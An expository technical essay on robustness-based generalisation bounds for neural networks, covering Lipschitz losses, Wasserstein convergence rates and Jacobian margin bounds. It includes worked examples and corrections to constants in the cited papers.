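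The same expression can be written as $(L^k/n)^{1/(k+2)}$, so halving $L$ reduces it as much as multiplying $n$ by $2^k$. At $k = 10$, a network with half the Lipschitz constant of another has the same bound with 1,000 training points as the other has with 1,024,000.

The best width depends on $L$ and so on the trained network, but Corollary 4 already allows a choice of cells after training.

### The constant for a network

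Xu and Mannor apply this to a network with $D$ layers and a single output, with absolute error as the loss (Example 7). Each unit applies an activation function to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Suppose that the absolute values of the weights into any unit sum to at most $\alpha$, and that the activation function has slope at most $\beta$. Let the distance between two vectors be their largest difference in any coordinate. If no output of one layer changes by more than $t$, the weighted sum at a unit in the next layer changes by at most $\alpha t$, and the unit's output by at most $\alpha\beta t$. After $D$ layers, the network's output changes by at most $\alpha^D\beta^D$ times the change in the input.

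The loss $|y - f(x)|$ also changes with the label $y$, by at most as much as $y$ does. Lemma 22 in the appendix therefore gives $L = 1 + \alpha^D\beta^D$. The statement of Example 7 omits the 1, which makes it false for some networks. If all the weights are zero, then $\alpha = 0$ and the statement gives $\varepsilon = 0$, but the loss varies with the label inside each cell. The omission makes little difference when $\alpha^D\beta^D$ is large. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $D = 10$, the constant is 1,025 instead of 1,024.

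With $L = 1{,}025$, though, making $\varepsilon = 0.1$ requires cells of width 1/10,250, and a ten-dimensional unit cube contains about $10^{40}$ of these. Each additional layer roughly doubles $L$, so at $k = 10$ keeping the same bound takes about 1,000 times as much data.

The number of units per layer does not appear in the constant. Xu and Mannor point out that this agrees with Bartlett's 1998 result that the size of the weights matters more than the number of units. But the constant is independent of width only if $\alpha$ stays fixed as the layers get wider. The usual random initialisation gives the weights into a unit with $N$ inputs a variance of $2/N$, so their absolute values sum to about $1.13\sqrt{N}$. The constant therefore grows with width through $\alpha$, which is at least about 36 for 1,000 inputs.

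Like other products over layers, $\alpha^D\beta^D$ can also be much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. For example, a network with identity activations and ten layers, each with two units whose weights are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, stretches distances by a factor of 32, while $\alpha^D\beta^D$ is 1,024.

### The largest gap a Lipschitz loss can have

Even with the exact $L$, the rate $n^{-1/(k+2)}$ is slower than necessary. The partition argument multiplies any probability that the sample puts in the wrong cell by the largest possible loss $M$, even if the right cell is adjacent. A Lipschitz loss can't change that much between neighbouring cells.

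The Wasserstein-1 distance $W_1$ charges the right amount. Think of the data distribution $\mu$ and the sample $\mu_n$ (weight $1/n$ on each training point) as two piles of sand of equal mass. $W_1(\mu, \mu_n)$ is the least average distance that the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. Moving a grain by a distance $t$ changes the loss at its position by at most $Lt$, so the expected loss and the training loss differ by at most $L\,W_1(\mu,\mu_n)$. A theorem known as Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality shows that nothing is lost in this step:

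$$\sup_{\ell\ \text{with Lipschitz constant}\ L}\left|\mathbb{E}_z\,\ell(z) - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i)\right| = L\,W_1(\mu,\mu_n).$$

The left-hand side covers every such loss at once, including the loss of a network trained on the same sample. The remaining step is to find how fast a sample approaches its distribution as the number of points grows.

Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, settled this for all dimensions. For data in a bounded region of $k$-dimensional space, the average of $W_1$ over samples is at most a constant times

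$$n^{-1/2}\ (k=1), \qquad n^{-1/2}\log(1+n)\ (k=2), \qquad n^{-1/k}\ (k\ge 3).$$

The same limits hold for unbounded data if the tails are light enough. It is sufficient that the average of $|z|^q$ is finite for some $q > 2$ when $k \le 2$, or for some $q > k/(k-1)$ when $k \ge 3$.

The proof combines partitions of the unit cube into cells of side $1/2$, $1/4$, and so on, with $2^{jk}$ cells at level $j$. The share of the sample that sits in the wrong cell at level $j$ is of order $\sqrt{2^{jk}/n}$. Correcting it only requires moves within cells of the previous level, whose side is $2^{-(j-1)}$. Each further level multiplies the misplaced share by $2^{k/2}$ and halves the distance.

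- At $k = 1$ the cost falls by a factor of 0.71 per level, so the coarsest level dominates and the total is of order $n^{-1/2}$.
- At $k = 2$ every level costs the same, which explains the logarithm.
- From $k = 3$ the finest level costs most, and it pays to continue until there are about as many cells as training points. The side of a cell is then $n^{-1/k}$.

*Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) also describes the single-level version, which gives the largest cell diameter plus the sum of the gaps between cell frequencies and cell probabilities. This is Xu and Mannor's bound for $L = M = 1$, and Weed and Bach remark that it is generally not tight.

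For $k \ge 3$, with $M = 1$ and constants ignored, the Wasserstein bound is $u = L\,n^{-1/k}$ and the optimised partition bound is $u^{k/(k+2)}$. The Wasserstein bound is smaller when $u < 1$, and both are vacuous when $u > 1$. So both begin to be informative at a sample size of order $L^k$, even though the Wasserstein bound has the better rate.

The constants matter too. For a ten-dimensional unit cube with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference, $L = 1$ and a million training points, the partition formula gives a bound of 0.51, or 0.54 if the grid must have a whole number of intervals per axis. The explicit constants in Fournier's *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (2022) give $1.81\,n^{-1/10}$, or 0.45. For straight-line distance in a ten-dimensional ball of diameter 1, the constant is 5.73 and the bound is 1.44, which is useless because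 no two points in the ball are more than 1 apart.

These are averages over samples, but adding a small term turns them into statements with 95% confidence. Weed and Bach prove that on a space of diameter 1, $W_1$ exceeds its average by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. For a million points, the added term is about 0.001.

The partition argument still has the advantage of needing the Lipschitz constant only near the training points, whereas the Wasserstein argument needs it everywhere because probability mass may have to travel further.

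### Which dimension counts

Weed and Bach show that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which for images can be smaller than the number of pixels. If the data have a density on a compact $k$-dimensional manifold with $k \ge 2$, $W_1$ shrinks as $n^{-1/k}$, up to an arbitrarily small change in the exponent, regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space. Their upper bound also allows the covering to leave out a small fraction of the probability, so a few outliers do not worsen the rate.

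The Wasserstein route gives a rate too slow to be useful if it uses the full number of input and output coordinates. Nguwi and Privault (2026) apply it this way in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function* and get a rate of $n^{-1/(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})}$. For 784 pixels and ten outputs, the factor $n^{-1/794}$ is still 0.986 with 60,000 training images. Their rate is $n^{-1/2}$ if independent test data replace the training set. They bound the weights using the initialisation and the learning rates, so one can compute their constants before training. But this bound on the weights grows exponentially with the number of training steps if both layers train at the same constant learning rate and the weight penalty is below 1.

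The rate is faster at first when the data form tight clusters. If the data lie in $m$ balls of radius $\Delta$ inside a region of diameter 1, Weed and Bach prove that the average of $W_1$ is at most $12\sqrt{m/n}$ as long as $n \le m/(4\Delta^2)$. With ten clusters of radius 0.01, this holds up to 25,000 points, where the bound is 0.24. Xu and Mannor's theorem gives a better bound here. With the clusters as cells and $L = M = 1$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and the square-root term is 0.03, so the bound is 0.05. But using the theorem this way requires knowing where the clusters are before seeing the sample. With many more points, the detail inside the clusters starts to matter and the rate slows to $n^{-1/k}$.

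*Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) applies the same theory to a network's embeddings, the outputs of one of its inner layers. The rate is faster when the embeddings have a low intrinsic dimension, and a Lipschitz constant bounds how much the remaining discrepancy affects the loss. This approach is attractive because embeddings may have far fewer dimensions than images. But Weed and Bach's theorem assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, so it applies directly to the embedded training points only if the layers that produce them were trained on other data.

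### When the constant grows with the data

So far $L$ has stayed fixed as $n$ grows, but in training it may grow with $n$, and with noisy labels it sometimes must. Suppose the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, so that no predictor has an expected squared error below $\sigma^2$. If a function's training error is $\sigma^2 - a$, its gap is at least $a$. For inputs in a bounded region of $d$-dimensional space with $d \ge 3$, the gap is also at most of order $L\,n^{-1/d}$ once $L$ is not small. So $L$ must be at least of order $a\,n^{1/d}$, and for fixed $a$ the bound does not tend to zero as $n$ grows.

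Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved this lower limit on $L$ for every class of functions, regardless of the number of parameters. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the matching upper limit. For predictors with values between $-1$ and $1$ and $d \ge 3$, it bounds the complexity of the squared losses by a constant times $(1 + L\cdot\text{diameter})\,n^{-1/d}$, plus a term of order $n^{-1/2}$. Unlike in Nguwi and Privault's bound, the label does not add to the dimension.

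The gap does stay at $a$ or more, so this is not a failure of the bound. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets are inaccurate or mislabelled. If these errors were random flips between the labels $-1$ and $+1$, the noise variance would be 0.13. A network that fits every training label would then have a gap of at least 0.13 in squared error, however many examples it had. The growth in $L$ can also be slow, since at $d = 10$ a thousandfold increase in data only requires $L$ to double. Without noise, a single Lipschitz function may fit any number of points.

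Some results assume that one limit on $L$ holds for all the computed solutions. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026), for example, uses this assumption to bound the expected generalisation error in terms of the same Wasserstein rate. The training scheme does not guarantee such a limit, and the text acknowledges that the assumption may be restrictive.

### A loss that no argument from $L$ can exclude

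For $k \ge 3$, $n^{-1/k}$ is the best rate that any argument from $L$ alone can reach, and a simple function shows why. Let the loss at $z$ be $L$ times the distance from $z$ to the nearest training point. This loss has Lipschitz constant $L$ and is zero on the whole training set. Suppose the data are uniform on the $k$-dimensional unit cube, with distance again measured by the largest coordinate difference. The points within distance $r$ of some training point fill at most $n(2r)^k$ of the cube, wherever the training points lie. Integrating $1 - n(2r)^k$ from $r = 0$ to $r = \frac12 n^{-1/k}$ gives a lower limit on the average distance, and so

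$$\text{gap} \ge \frac{k}{2(k+1)}\,L\,n^{-1/k}.$$

(If the loss may not exceed $M$, cap it there. The inequality still holds as long as $L\,n^{-1/k} \le 2M$.)

A theorem that assumes nothing about the network except $L$ must allow for this loss. With $L = 1$, $k = 10$ and a million points, the gap is at least 0.11, while Fournier's upper limit on the average is 0.45. A better proof could therefore improve the bound by at most a factor of about four. The table shows how much data is needed for several dimensions, with $L = 1$ in the last column.

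| Intrinsic dimension $k$ | Data needed to halve the partition bound | Data needed to halve the Wasserstein bound | Fewest points that could guarantee a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 times | 8 times | 53 |
| 5 | 128 times | 32 times | about 1,300 |
| 10 | 4,096 times | 1,024 times | 3.8 million |
| 20 | 4.2 million times | 1.0 million times | $3.6 \times 10^{13}$ |

Choosing the training points more carefully would not improve the rate. Weed and Bach prove that for regular $k$-dimensional data, no set of $n$ points, however weighted, approximates the distribution at a better rate for all Lipschitz functions at once.

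These arguments give no useful bound for the ten-layer network with $L = 1{,}025$. A loss with this Lipschitz constant could be $L$ times the distance to the nearest training point, capped at 1. In a ten-dimensional cube with a million training points, that loss is zero at every training point and 1 on all but $10^{-21}$ of the cube. The network may still generalise well, but its Lipschitz constant is no evidence that it does. A better bound needs a further fact that rules out this loss, such as a limit on the layers' weights too tight for the network to compute the distance to a million separate points.

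## Sokolic et al.: bounding the input margin with the Jacobian

Because the 0-1 loss has no finite Lipschitz constant, Sokolić and colleagues worked with the input margin instead and used the Jacobian to bound it from below. *Margin Preservation of Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016), the first version of their paper, did this for two classes and for networks with ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. They then extended the argument to many classes, pooling layers and other activation functions, and published the result in *IEEE Transactions on Signal Processing* in August 2017. Their May 2017 preprint gets a factor of 2 wrong in the extension to many classes. The mistake is easy to find with a small network and to repair.

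### A margin in place of a Lipschitz loss

Suppose that every training point has an input margin above $\gamma$. The partition that gave $\varepsilon = 0$ for two labels then works for $c$ classes too, with $K = c\,N(\gamma/2)$ cells (Theorem 2). If the data lie on a $k$-dimensional manifold with $N(\gamma/2) \le (2C/\gamma)^k$, Xu and Mannor's bound becomes

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2c\ln 2}{n}}\left(\frac{2C}{\gamma}\right)^{k/2} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

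For two classes on the unit square with $\gamma = 0.1$, a 15-by-15 grid has cells with a diagonal of 0.094, so $K = 450$ is enough. With 100,000 training points and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 7.9 percentage points.

For a fixed $\gamma$, halving the bound takes four times as many training points in any dimension, whereas halving the optimised bound for a Lipschitz loss took 4,096 times as many at $k = 10$. The difference is entirely due to $\varepsilon = 0$, which removes the term that forced the cells to shrink as $n$ grew.

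But $\gamma$ is the smallest margin in the training set, and it may not stay fixed as the sample grows. Two training points with different labels at distance $t$ cannot both have margins above $t/2$, since the network would have to assign both labels to the point halfway between them. Where classes overlap, the smallest such $t$ shrinks as the sample grows. There are of order $n^2$ such pairs, and each lies within distance $t$ with probability of order $t^k$, so the closest pair is about $n^{-2/k}$ apart. Then $\gamma^{-k/2}$ grows at least like $n$, and the bound grows like $\sqrt{n}$ as data are added. So the theorem as stated suits classes with empty space between them. For other data, one can fix $\gamma$, allow some training points to have smaller margins, and account for those points through pseudo-robustness.

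### From the outputs back to the inputs

For a linear two-class classifier with weight vector $w$, the input margin is $|f(x)|/\|w\|$. Guo and Zhang (2021), in *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*, say that finding such a formula for deep networks is very challenging, if not impossible. We can easily compute the score gap at the output, but we also need to know how far the input has to move before that gap closes.

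A small network will serve as the example throughout. It multiplies the input by $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, applies ReLU and multiplies by $\mathrm{diag}(1,2)$, so

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (2\max(x_1,0),\; 2\max(x_2,0)).$$

Let $x$ and $x'$ be any two inputs and move from one to the other in a straight line, so that the position at time $t$ is $x + t(x'-x)$. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate $J(x+t(x'-x))\,(x'-x)$. Adding up these changes from $t=0$ to $t=1$ gives Theorem 3:

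$$f(x') - f(x) = \bar J\,(x'-x), \qquad \bar J = \int_0^1 J(x+t(x'-x))\,dt.$$

A ReLU network is linear on each of its regions, so $\bar J$ is a weighted average of the Jacobians of the regions that the segment crosses. In the example, the Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(2,2)$ on half of the segment from $(2,1)$ to $(-2,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0,2)$ on the other half, so the average is $\mathrm{diag}(1,2)$. Multiplying this by the displacement $(-4,0)$ gives $(-4,0)$, which matches the change in output from $(4,2)$ to $(0,2)$.

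Now let $x_i$ be a training point with correct class $y$, score gap $s > 0$ and input margin $\gamma$. At distance $\gamma$ there is a point $x^*$ where some other class $j$ ties with $y$. Let $u$ be the vector with 1 in position $y$, $-1$ in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere, so that $u\cdot f$ is the difference between these two outputs. It is at least $s$ at $x_i$ and 0 at $x^*$. Therefore

$$s \;\le\; u\cdot\big(f(x_i)-f(x^*)\big) \;=\; u\cdot \bar J\,(x_i-x^*) \;\le\; \sqrt2\,\|\bar J\|\,\gamma,$$

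where $\sqrt2$ is the length of $u$. Dividing gives a lower limit on the margin:

$$\gamma \ge \frac{s}{\sqrt2\,\|\bar J\|}.$$

The $\sqrt2$ is there because two coordinates of the output can change at once. The nearest tie to an output of $(4,2)$ is $(3,3)$. Each coordinate changes by 1, so the output moves a distance of only $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ to close a gap of 2.

Sokolić and colleagues take $j$ to be the runner-up at $x_i$ and assume that the nearest boundary is the one with that class. But a third class with a lower score may overtake the predicted class at a shorter distance in some direction. Choosing $j$ as the class that ties at $x^*$ avoids the problem.

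Others had already linked the output margin to the input margin. *How Can Deep Rectifier Networks Achieve Linear Separability and Preserve Distances?*, from 2015, argues that if the hidden layers nearly preserve distances, a wide-margin linear classifier on the last layer also has nearly the widest margin in the original data space. Sokolić and colleagues added the connection to Xu and Mannor's theorem and a weaker requirement. The network may shrink or distort distances, as long as it doesn't stretch them much near the training points.

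### Four denominators

Nobody knows $x^*$ in advance, so we have to replace $\|\bar J\|$ with something larger that covers every possible $x^*$. Theorem 4 offers four choices, in order of increasing size:

- the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian within distance $\gamma$ of the training point
- the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian anywhere in the convex hull of the input space (the smallest convex set that contains it)
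- the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices
- the product of their Frobenius norms, where the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries

Call whichever of these one uses $L$. The theorem, with the constant corrected, is $\gamma \ge s/(\sqrt2 L)$ for each of them.

The local version has the unknown $\gamma$ on both sides, but we can apply it by fixing a radius $r$. If the largest Jacobian norm within $r$ of the training point is below $s/(\sqrt2 r)$, the margin exceeds $r$. Computing that largest norm is hard for a deep network, so the cruder versions are still useful.

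The convex hull is needed because the straight line between two data points usually leaves the data. For photographs, the line passes through blends of two images, and the network's behaviour on such blends doesn't affect the error rate. Sokolić and colleagues also prove a version that follows a curve inside the data manifold (Theorem 6). The change in the output is then at most the distance along the manifold times the largest Jacobian norm on the curve. Measuring distance along the manifold can't reduce the covering number at the same radius, although they suggest that it may reduce the covering number. The path along the manifold is never shorter than the straight line, so a ball measured that way fits inside the ordinary ball with the same centre and radius. Any gain has to come from the margin, which can be larger when measured along the manifold.

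The two products follow from the structure of a layer. Its Jacobian is the weight matrix times a diagonal matrix of activation slopes. These slopes are 0 or 1 for ReLU and at most 1 for the other activations in the paper, so a layer stretches distances by at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix. Max-pooling and average pooling over non-overlapping regions, as the paper normalises them, have a Jacobian of norm 1. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, but it can be much larger. A matrix with $M$ rows of length 1 has Frobenius norm $\sqrt M$, while its spectral norm is $\sqrt M$ if all the rows point the same way and 1 if they are orthogonal. For a layer with 784 units, the Frobenius norm can be 28 times the spectral norm.

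### Checking the constant by hand

At the input $(2,1)$ the example network has outputs $(4,2)$, a gap of 2. The outputs tie where $x_1 = x_2$, so the true margin is the distance from $(2,1)$ to that line, 0.707. The Jacobian is twice the identity matrix near this input, and its norm is at most 2 everywhere. Each weight matrix has spectral norm 2 and Frobenius norm $\sqrt5$. The table compares each bound with the true margin.

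| Choice of $L$ | Value | Margin bound $s/(\sqrt2L)$ | As printed, $\sqrt2s/L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian near the point | 2 | 0.707 | 1.414 |
| Jacobian over the hull | 2 | 0.707 | 1.414 |
| Product of spectral norms | 4 | 0.354 | 0.707 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 5 | 0.283 | 0.566 |

The corrected Jacobian versions are exact here. The spectral version loses a factor of 2 because the two layers stretch different directions.

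The printed Jacobian versions give twice the true margin. They imply that no input within 1.414 of $(2,1)$ changes the classification, but $(1.4, 1.6)$ is only 0.85 away and is classified differently, with outputs $(2.8, 3.2)$. The mistake is in the proof. The preprint defines the score as $\sqrt2$ times the gap, writes it as the product of the output with the vector $\sqrt2\,u$, and then treats that vector as having length 1, when its length is 2. The unit vector is $u/\sqrt2$, so the score should be the gap divided by $\sqrt2$, and the rest of the proof then holds. The two-class version had the right constant, because it divided by the length of the classifier's weight vector. The survey by Jakubovitz and colleagues, which shares two authors with the preprint, defines the output margin as the plain gap.

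The printed spectral and Frobenius versions hold in the example, but not in general. For the network $f(x) = x$, the input $(2,1)$ has a gap of 1 and a true margin of 0.707. The printed formula gives 1.414 for the Jacobian and spectral versions and 1 for the Frobenius version, all larger than the true margin. Anyone unsure which constant a copy of the theorem uses can quickly run the same check.

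Networks that end in a softmax, which turns the outputs into positive numbers that sum to 1, are a partial exception. The proof bounds the norm of the softmax Jacobian by 1, but the norm is at most 1/2, because the row sums that the proof bounds are $2p(1-p)$ for an output probability $p$. This extra factor of 2 cancels the mistake in the two product versions, so they are correct as printed for softmax outputs. The two Jacobian versions are still wrong, because their $L$ already includes the softmax.

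A second slip concerns the conditions that the preprint places on the weights. For a target margin $\gamma$, its constraint sets (39) to (42) require $L$ to be at most $\gamma$ times the score. That would allow a steeper network when one wants a wider margin. The condition should be that $L$ is at most the score divided by $\gamma$, which in terms of the gap is

$$L \le \frac{s}{\sqrt2\,\gamma}.$$

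The first version of the paper had this the right way round, too.

The margin depends only on how fast the difference between two outputs can change, so the norm of the gradient of $f_y - f_j$ can replace $\sqrt2\,\|J\|$. This removes the factor of $\sqrt2$ and often a much larger loss. For example, a linear network with outputs $x_1 + 10x_2$ and $-x_1 + 10x_2$ has a gap of 2 and a true margin of 1 at the input $(1,0)$. Its Jacobian has norm 14.1, almost all of it from a direction in which both outputs rise together, so the Jacobian bound is 0.1. The difference between the outputs is $2x_1$, whose gradient has length 2, which gives the exact margin of 1. In the two-class paper, Sokolić and colleagues bounded exactly this quantity and pointed out that only the direction across the boundary matters. The version for many classes uses the simpler full Jacobian instead.

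### The generalisation bound

Let $s$ now be the smallest score gap in the training set. Putting $\gamma = s/(\sqrt2L)$ into the margin bound gives Corollary 3, in its corrected form:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2c\ln 2}{n}}\left(\frac{2\sqrt2\,C\,L}{s}\right)^{k/2} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The bound therefore scales as $(L/s)^{k/2}/\sqrt n$. One must fix $\gamma$ before seeing the data unless one uses Xu and Mannor's list of partitions, which adds a small logarithmic term.

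The bound depends on $L$ and $s$ only through their ratio, $L/s$. If the network has linear outputs, doubling the last weight matrix doubles both the gap and the Jacobian and leaves the bound unchanged, as it should, because the classifier hasn't changed. A large gap alone is therefore not evidence of a large margin.

With the gap fixed, the margin bound in Corollary 3 scales as $(L^k/n)^{1/2}$, whereas the bound for a Lipschitz loss scaled as $(L^k/n)^{1/(k+2)}$. Both become informative only when $n$ is of order $L^k$, which is very large for images. Beyond that point, the margin bound falls much faster.

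The factor of 2 in the preprint makes the bound too small by a factor of $2^{k/2}$, which is 2 for two-dimensional data, 32 at $k=10$ and 1,024 at $k=20$. At $k=10$, it takes 1,024 times as many training points to get the same guarantee from the corrected theorem. The mistake doesn't affect the rate in $n$ or the dependence on $L$, so it doesn't change the paper's qualitative conclusions.

### Is the bound independent of depth and width?

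Corollary 3 doesn't mention the number of layers or their size. Sokolić and colleagues make a good deal of this, and compare it with a bound that Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro had published in 2015 for ReLU networks with $D$ layers. If the product of the Frobenius norms is at most $C_F$ and the inputs are bounded, that bound scales as

$$\frac{2^{D-1}\,C_F}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 100 layers, $2^{D-1}$ is about $6\times10^{29}$, and offsetting it would take about $4\times10^{59}$ training points. Networks of that depth generalised from ordinary training sets in 2016, so the factor cannot reflect how generalisation error actually depends on depth.

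Suppose that every weight matrix has orthonormal rows (rows of length 1 at right angles to each other). Every spectral norm is then 1, so $L \le 1$ at any depth. If every training score is also at least 1, the margin bound reduces to a constant that depends on the data, raised to the power $k/2$ and divided by $\sqrt n$. The 2015 paper had left open whether one can control the capacity of ReLU networks independently of depth, and Sokolić and colleagues offer this result as a possible answer. Vidal, Bruna and colleagues (2017) repeat that margin bounds are independent of depth and size in *Mathematics of Deep Learning*, a tutorial that shares one author with the Sokolić paper.

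The statement is true of the formula when $L/s$ is given, but whether it's true of networks depends on how $L/s$ changes as they get deeper, and orthonormal rows are a special case. If each of 100 layers has a spectral norm of 1.1, their product is about 13,800, and at $k=10$ the bound grows by a factor of $5\times10^{20}$. At the same $k$, a spectral norm of 1.15 per layer doubles the bound with every layer, which is the growth that Sokolic et al. objected to in the older bound. The product may overstate the norm of the true Jacobian, but then the argument for independence from depth rests on measurements of the Jacobian rather than on the theorem.

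The assumption about the scores is also stronger than it looks. Suppose two training points with different labels are a distance $t$ apart and both have a gap of at least $s$. The difference between the two relevant outputs must change by at least $2s$ from one point to the other, and it can change by at most $\sqrt2Lt$, so $s \le Lt/\sqrt2$. With $L = 1$, a gap of 1 everywhere means that differently labelled training points are all at least 1.41 apart. Orthonormal layers can't create separation that the data lack, so in this special case the depth drops out because the assumption requires the data to be separated already.

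Width has a similar problem. A layer can have orthonormal rows only if it has no more units than inputs, because 785 nonzero vectors in 784 dimensions can't all be at right angles. If a layer has 784 inputs and 4,704 units, with rows of length 1, its squared singular values add up to 4,704 and at most 784 of them are nonzero. The largest singular value is therefore at least $\sqrt6$, or about 2.45.

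Sokolić and colleagues acknowledge that the two bounds are not directly comparable, since theirs includes a covering number and the older one doesn't. In effect, they replaced a term exponential in depth with one exponential in the intrinsic dimension. The older bound was also a weak baseline. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) proved a bound proportional to the product of the spectral norms times a correction factor, without raising the product to the power $k/2$.

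The first version of the paper argues more optimistically that deeper networks might generalise better because they can draw more complicated boundaries and so reach wider margins. That is possible, but ordinary training doesn't seem to lead to wide margins. Guo and Zhang point out that if it did, small adversarial changes would not fool networks so easily. For linear networks on separable data, gradient descent does converge to the widest margin, but the distance to it shrinks only like $1/\log t$ with the number of steps $t$, which is too slow to matter in practice.

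### Residual and normalised networks

The Jacobian versions of Theorem 4 apply to any architecture with a Jacobian, which is probably the most useful feature of the approach. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input. If the added part has Jacobian $J_l$, the block has Jacobian $I + J_l$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The network's Jacobian is the product of these, so its norm is at most the product of the factors $1 + \|J_l\|$. With 100 blocks, this bound is 2.7 if $\|J_l\| = 0.01$. If $\|J_l\| = 0.1$, it is 13,800, the same as for 100 ordinary layers of norm 1.1.

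Multiplying out the product gives a sum over all the sub-networks formed by skipping some of the blocks. Sokolić and colleagues observe that many terms involve one block and only one term involves all of them, which agrees with the view that a residual network behaves like a collection of shallow ones. But counting terms doesn't show that the shallow ones dominate, since with 100 blocks most terms pass through about 50. The shallow terms dominate when the $J_l$ are small. If $\|J_l\| = 0.01$ for each of the 100 blocks, the one-block terms contribute at most 1 in total, the two-block terms about 0.5 and the three-block terms about 0.16.

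Weight normalisation rescales every row of a weight matrix to length 1. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's output by its spread over the training examples. Theorem 5 shows that a batch-normalised ReLU network can be rewritten as one with rows of length 1 in every weight matrix except the last. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so each unit's scale can be moved into the next layer, and layer by layer the leftover scale collects in the last matrix.

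The theory supports a weaker conclusion than the abstract's claim that both methods "enjoy good generalization properties". Rows of length 1 fix the Frobenius norm of a layer with $M$ units at $\sqrt M$, but the spectral norm can still be anywhere between 1 and $\sqrt M$. The theory does show that a large Frobenius norm needn't mean a small margin. This matters because the Frobenius norms of a normalised network grow with every added unit, which worsens the bounds that use them.

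### What the Jacobians of trained networks looked like

To test which version of the bound tracks the true generalisation error, Sokolić and colleagues trained weight-normalised networks on 5,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. The networks had 2 to 5 layers, with hidden layers of 784 to 4,704 units, and every run was repeated five times. All configurations reached 100% training accuracy except the smallest, which reached 99.6%. Test accuracy rose with both depth and width, so the true generalisation error fell.

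The Frobenius version predicts the opposite. The narrowest hidden layers have a Frobenius norm of 28, so going from two layers to five multiplies $L$ by $28^3$, about 22,000. The smallest training score did increase with size, but by far too little to offset this. The spectral norms were much smaller than the Frobenius norms but all above 1, so their product also grows with depth. The hull version also looks too pessimistic, because the largest Jacobian norm on the test images increased with depth. Only the largest Jacobian norm on the training images fell as networks became deeper and wider. Sokolic et al. use this norm as a stand-in for the Jacobian near the training points, and consider its fall a reasonable explanation of why the larger networks generalised better.

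The stand-in is the weak point. These networks end in a softmax, and for the deeper ones the smallest training score, in the preprint's scaling, was close to its maximum of $\sqrt2$, so the network gave the correct class a probability near 1 on every training image. A softmax is almost flat there, so if the measured Jacobian includes the softmax, as the one in the theorem does, it will be tiny at the training points whatever the layers below do.

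The example network shows how misleading this can be. With a softmax on top, the probabilities at $(2,1)$ differ by 0.76 and the Jacobian there has norm 0.42. The margin formula then gives 1.28, but the true margin is 0.707. At $(20,10)$ the Jacobian has norm $8\times10^{-9}$, and the formula gives a margin of about 86 million when the true margin is 7.07.

The theorem avoids this problem because it uses the largest Jacobian norm in the whole ball. The score falls from $s$ at the training point to zero at the boundary, so that largest norm is at least $s/(\sqrt2\gamma)$, however flat the network is at the training point. Penalising the Jacobian at the training points, as Sokolic et al. went on to do, may still be a good training method, but a small Jacobian norm there doesn't certify a margin.

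## How many training points the margin bound needs

The margin bound in Corollary 3 is Xu and Mannor's bound with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $K = c\,(2C/\gamma)^k$ cells, so it drops below 1 only when the number of training points $n$ exceeds about $1.39K$. With ten classes, $k = 10$ and a margin $\gamma$ equal to the manifold's constant $C$, $K$ is $10 \times 2^{10} = 10{,}240$, and the bound is vacuous for fewer than about 14,200 training points. With 60,000 points, the size of the MNIST training set, the bound is 0.49. Reducing it to 0.1 would require 1.4 million points.

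If the network's Lipschitz constant doubles and the score gaps stay the same, the guaranteed margin halves, $K$ grows by a factor of $2^{10}$ to 10.5 million, and the bound becomes 15.6. Restoring the earlier bound takes 1,024 times the data, or 61 million images. The sharper last step in Xu and Mannor's proof would halve both bounds, to 0.24 and 7.8, and lower the threshold to about $0.35K$.

*Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) objects that robustness bounds are generally not tight, because they rest on unspecified covering numbers that may be large. Whether these covering numbers are too large for real data depends on the intrinsic dimension and the margin, both of which can be measured.

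### Covering numbers for structured data

Besides the formula for manifolds, Sokolić and colleagues give covering numbers for two kinds of structured data. Covering a mixture of $G$ Gaussians, each spread over at most $k$ directions, takes at most $G(1+2/\rho)^k$ balls of radius $\rho$. Covering signals that each combine $k$ of $G$ fixed building blocks takes at most $\binom{G}{k}(1+2/\rho)^k$, because every choice of $k$ blocks spans its own $k$-dimensional space. Both formulas apply only to data scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, since Gaussian samples and such signals can otherwise be arbitrarily large.

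Like the manifold formula, both are exponential in $k$, and the number of ways to choose the building blocks can make them much larger. With 784 building blocks and $k = 10$, there are $2.3\times10^{22}$ choices.

These are upper limits, and the true covering number may be far smaller. Comparing volumes shows that covering a $k$-dimensional ball of radius 1 takes at least $(1/\rho)^k$ balls of radius $\rho$, so for $k = 10$ and $\rho = 1/2$ the covering number is between 1,024 and 9.8 million. The worked case uses 1,024, which corresponds to a margin as large as the ball's radius. Any two training points with different labels would then have to sit at opposite ends of the ball, which is impossible with ten classes.

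### The intrinsic dimension of image datasets

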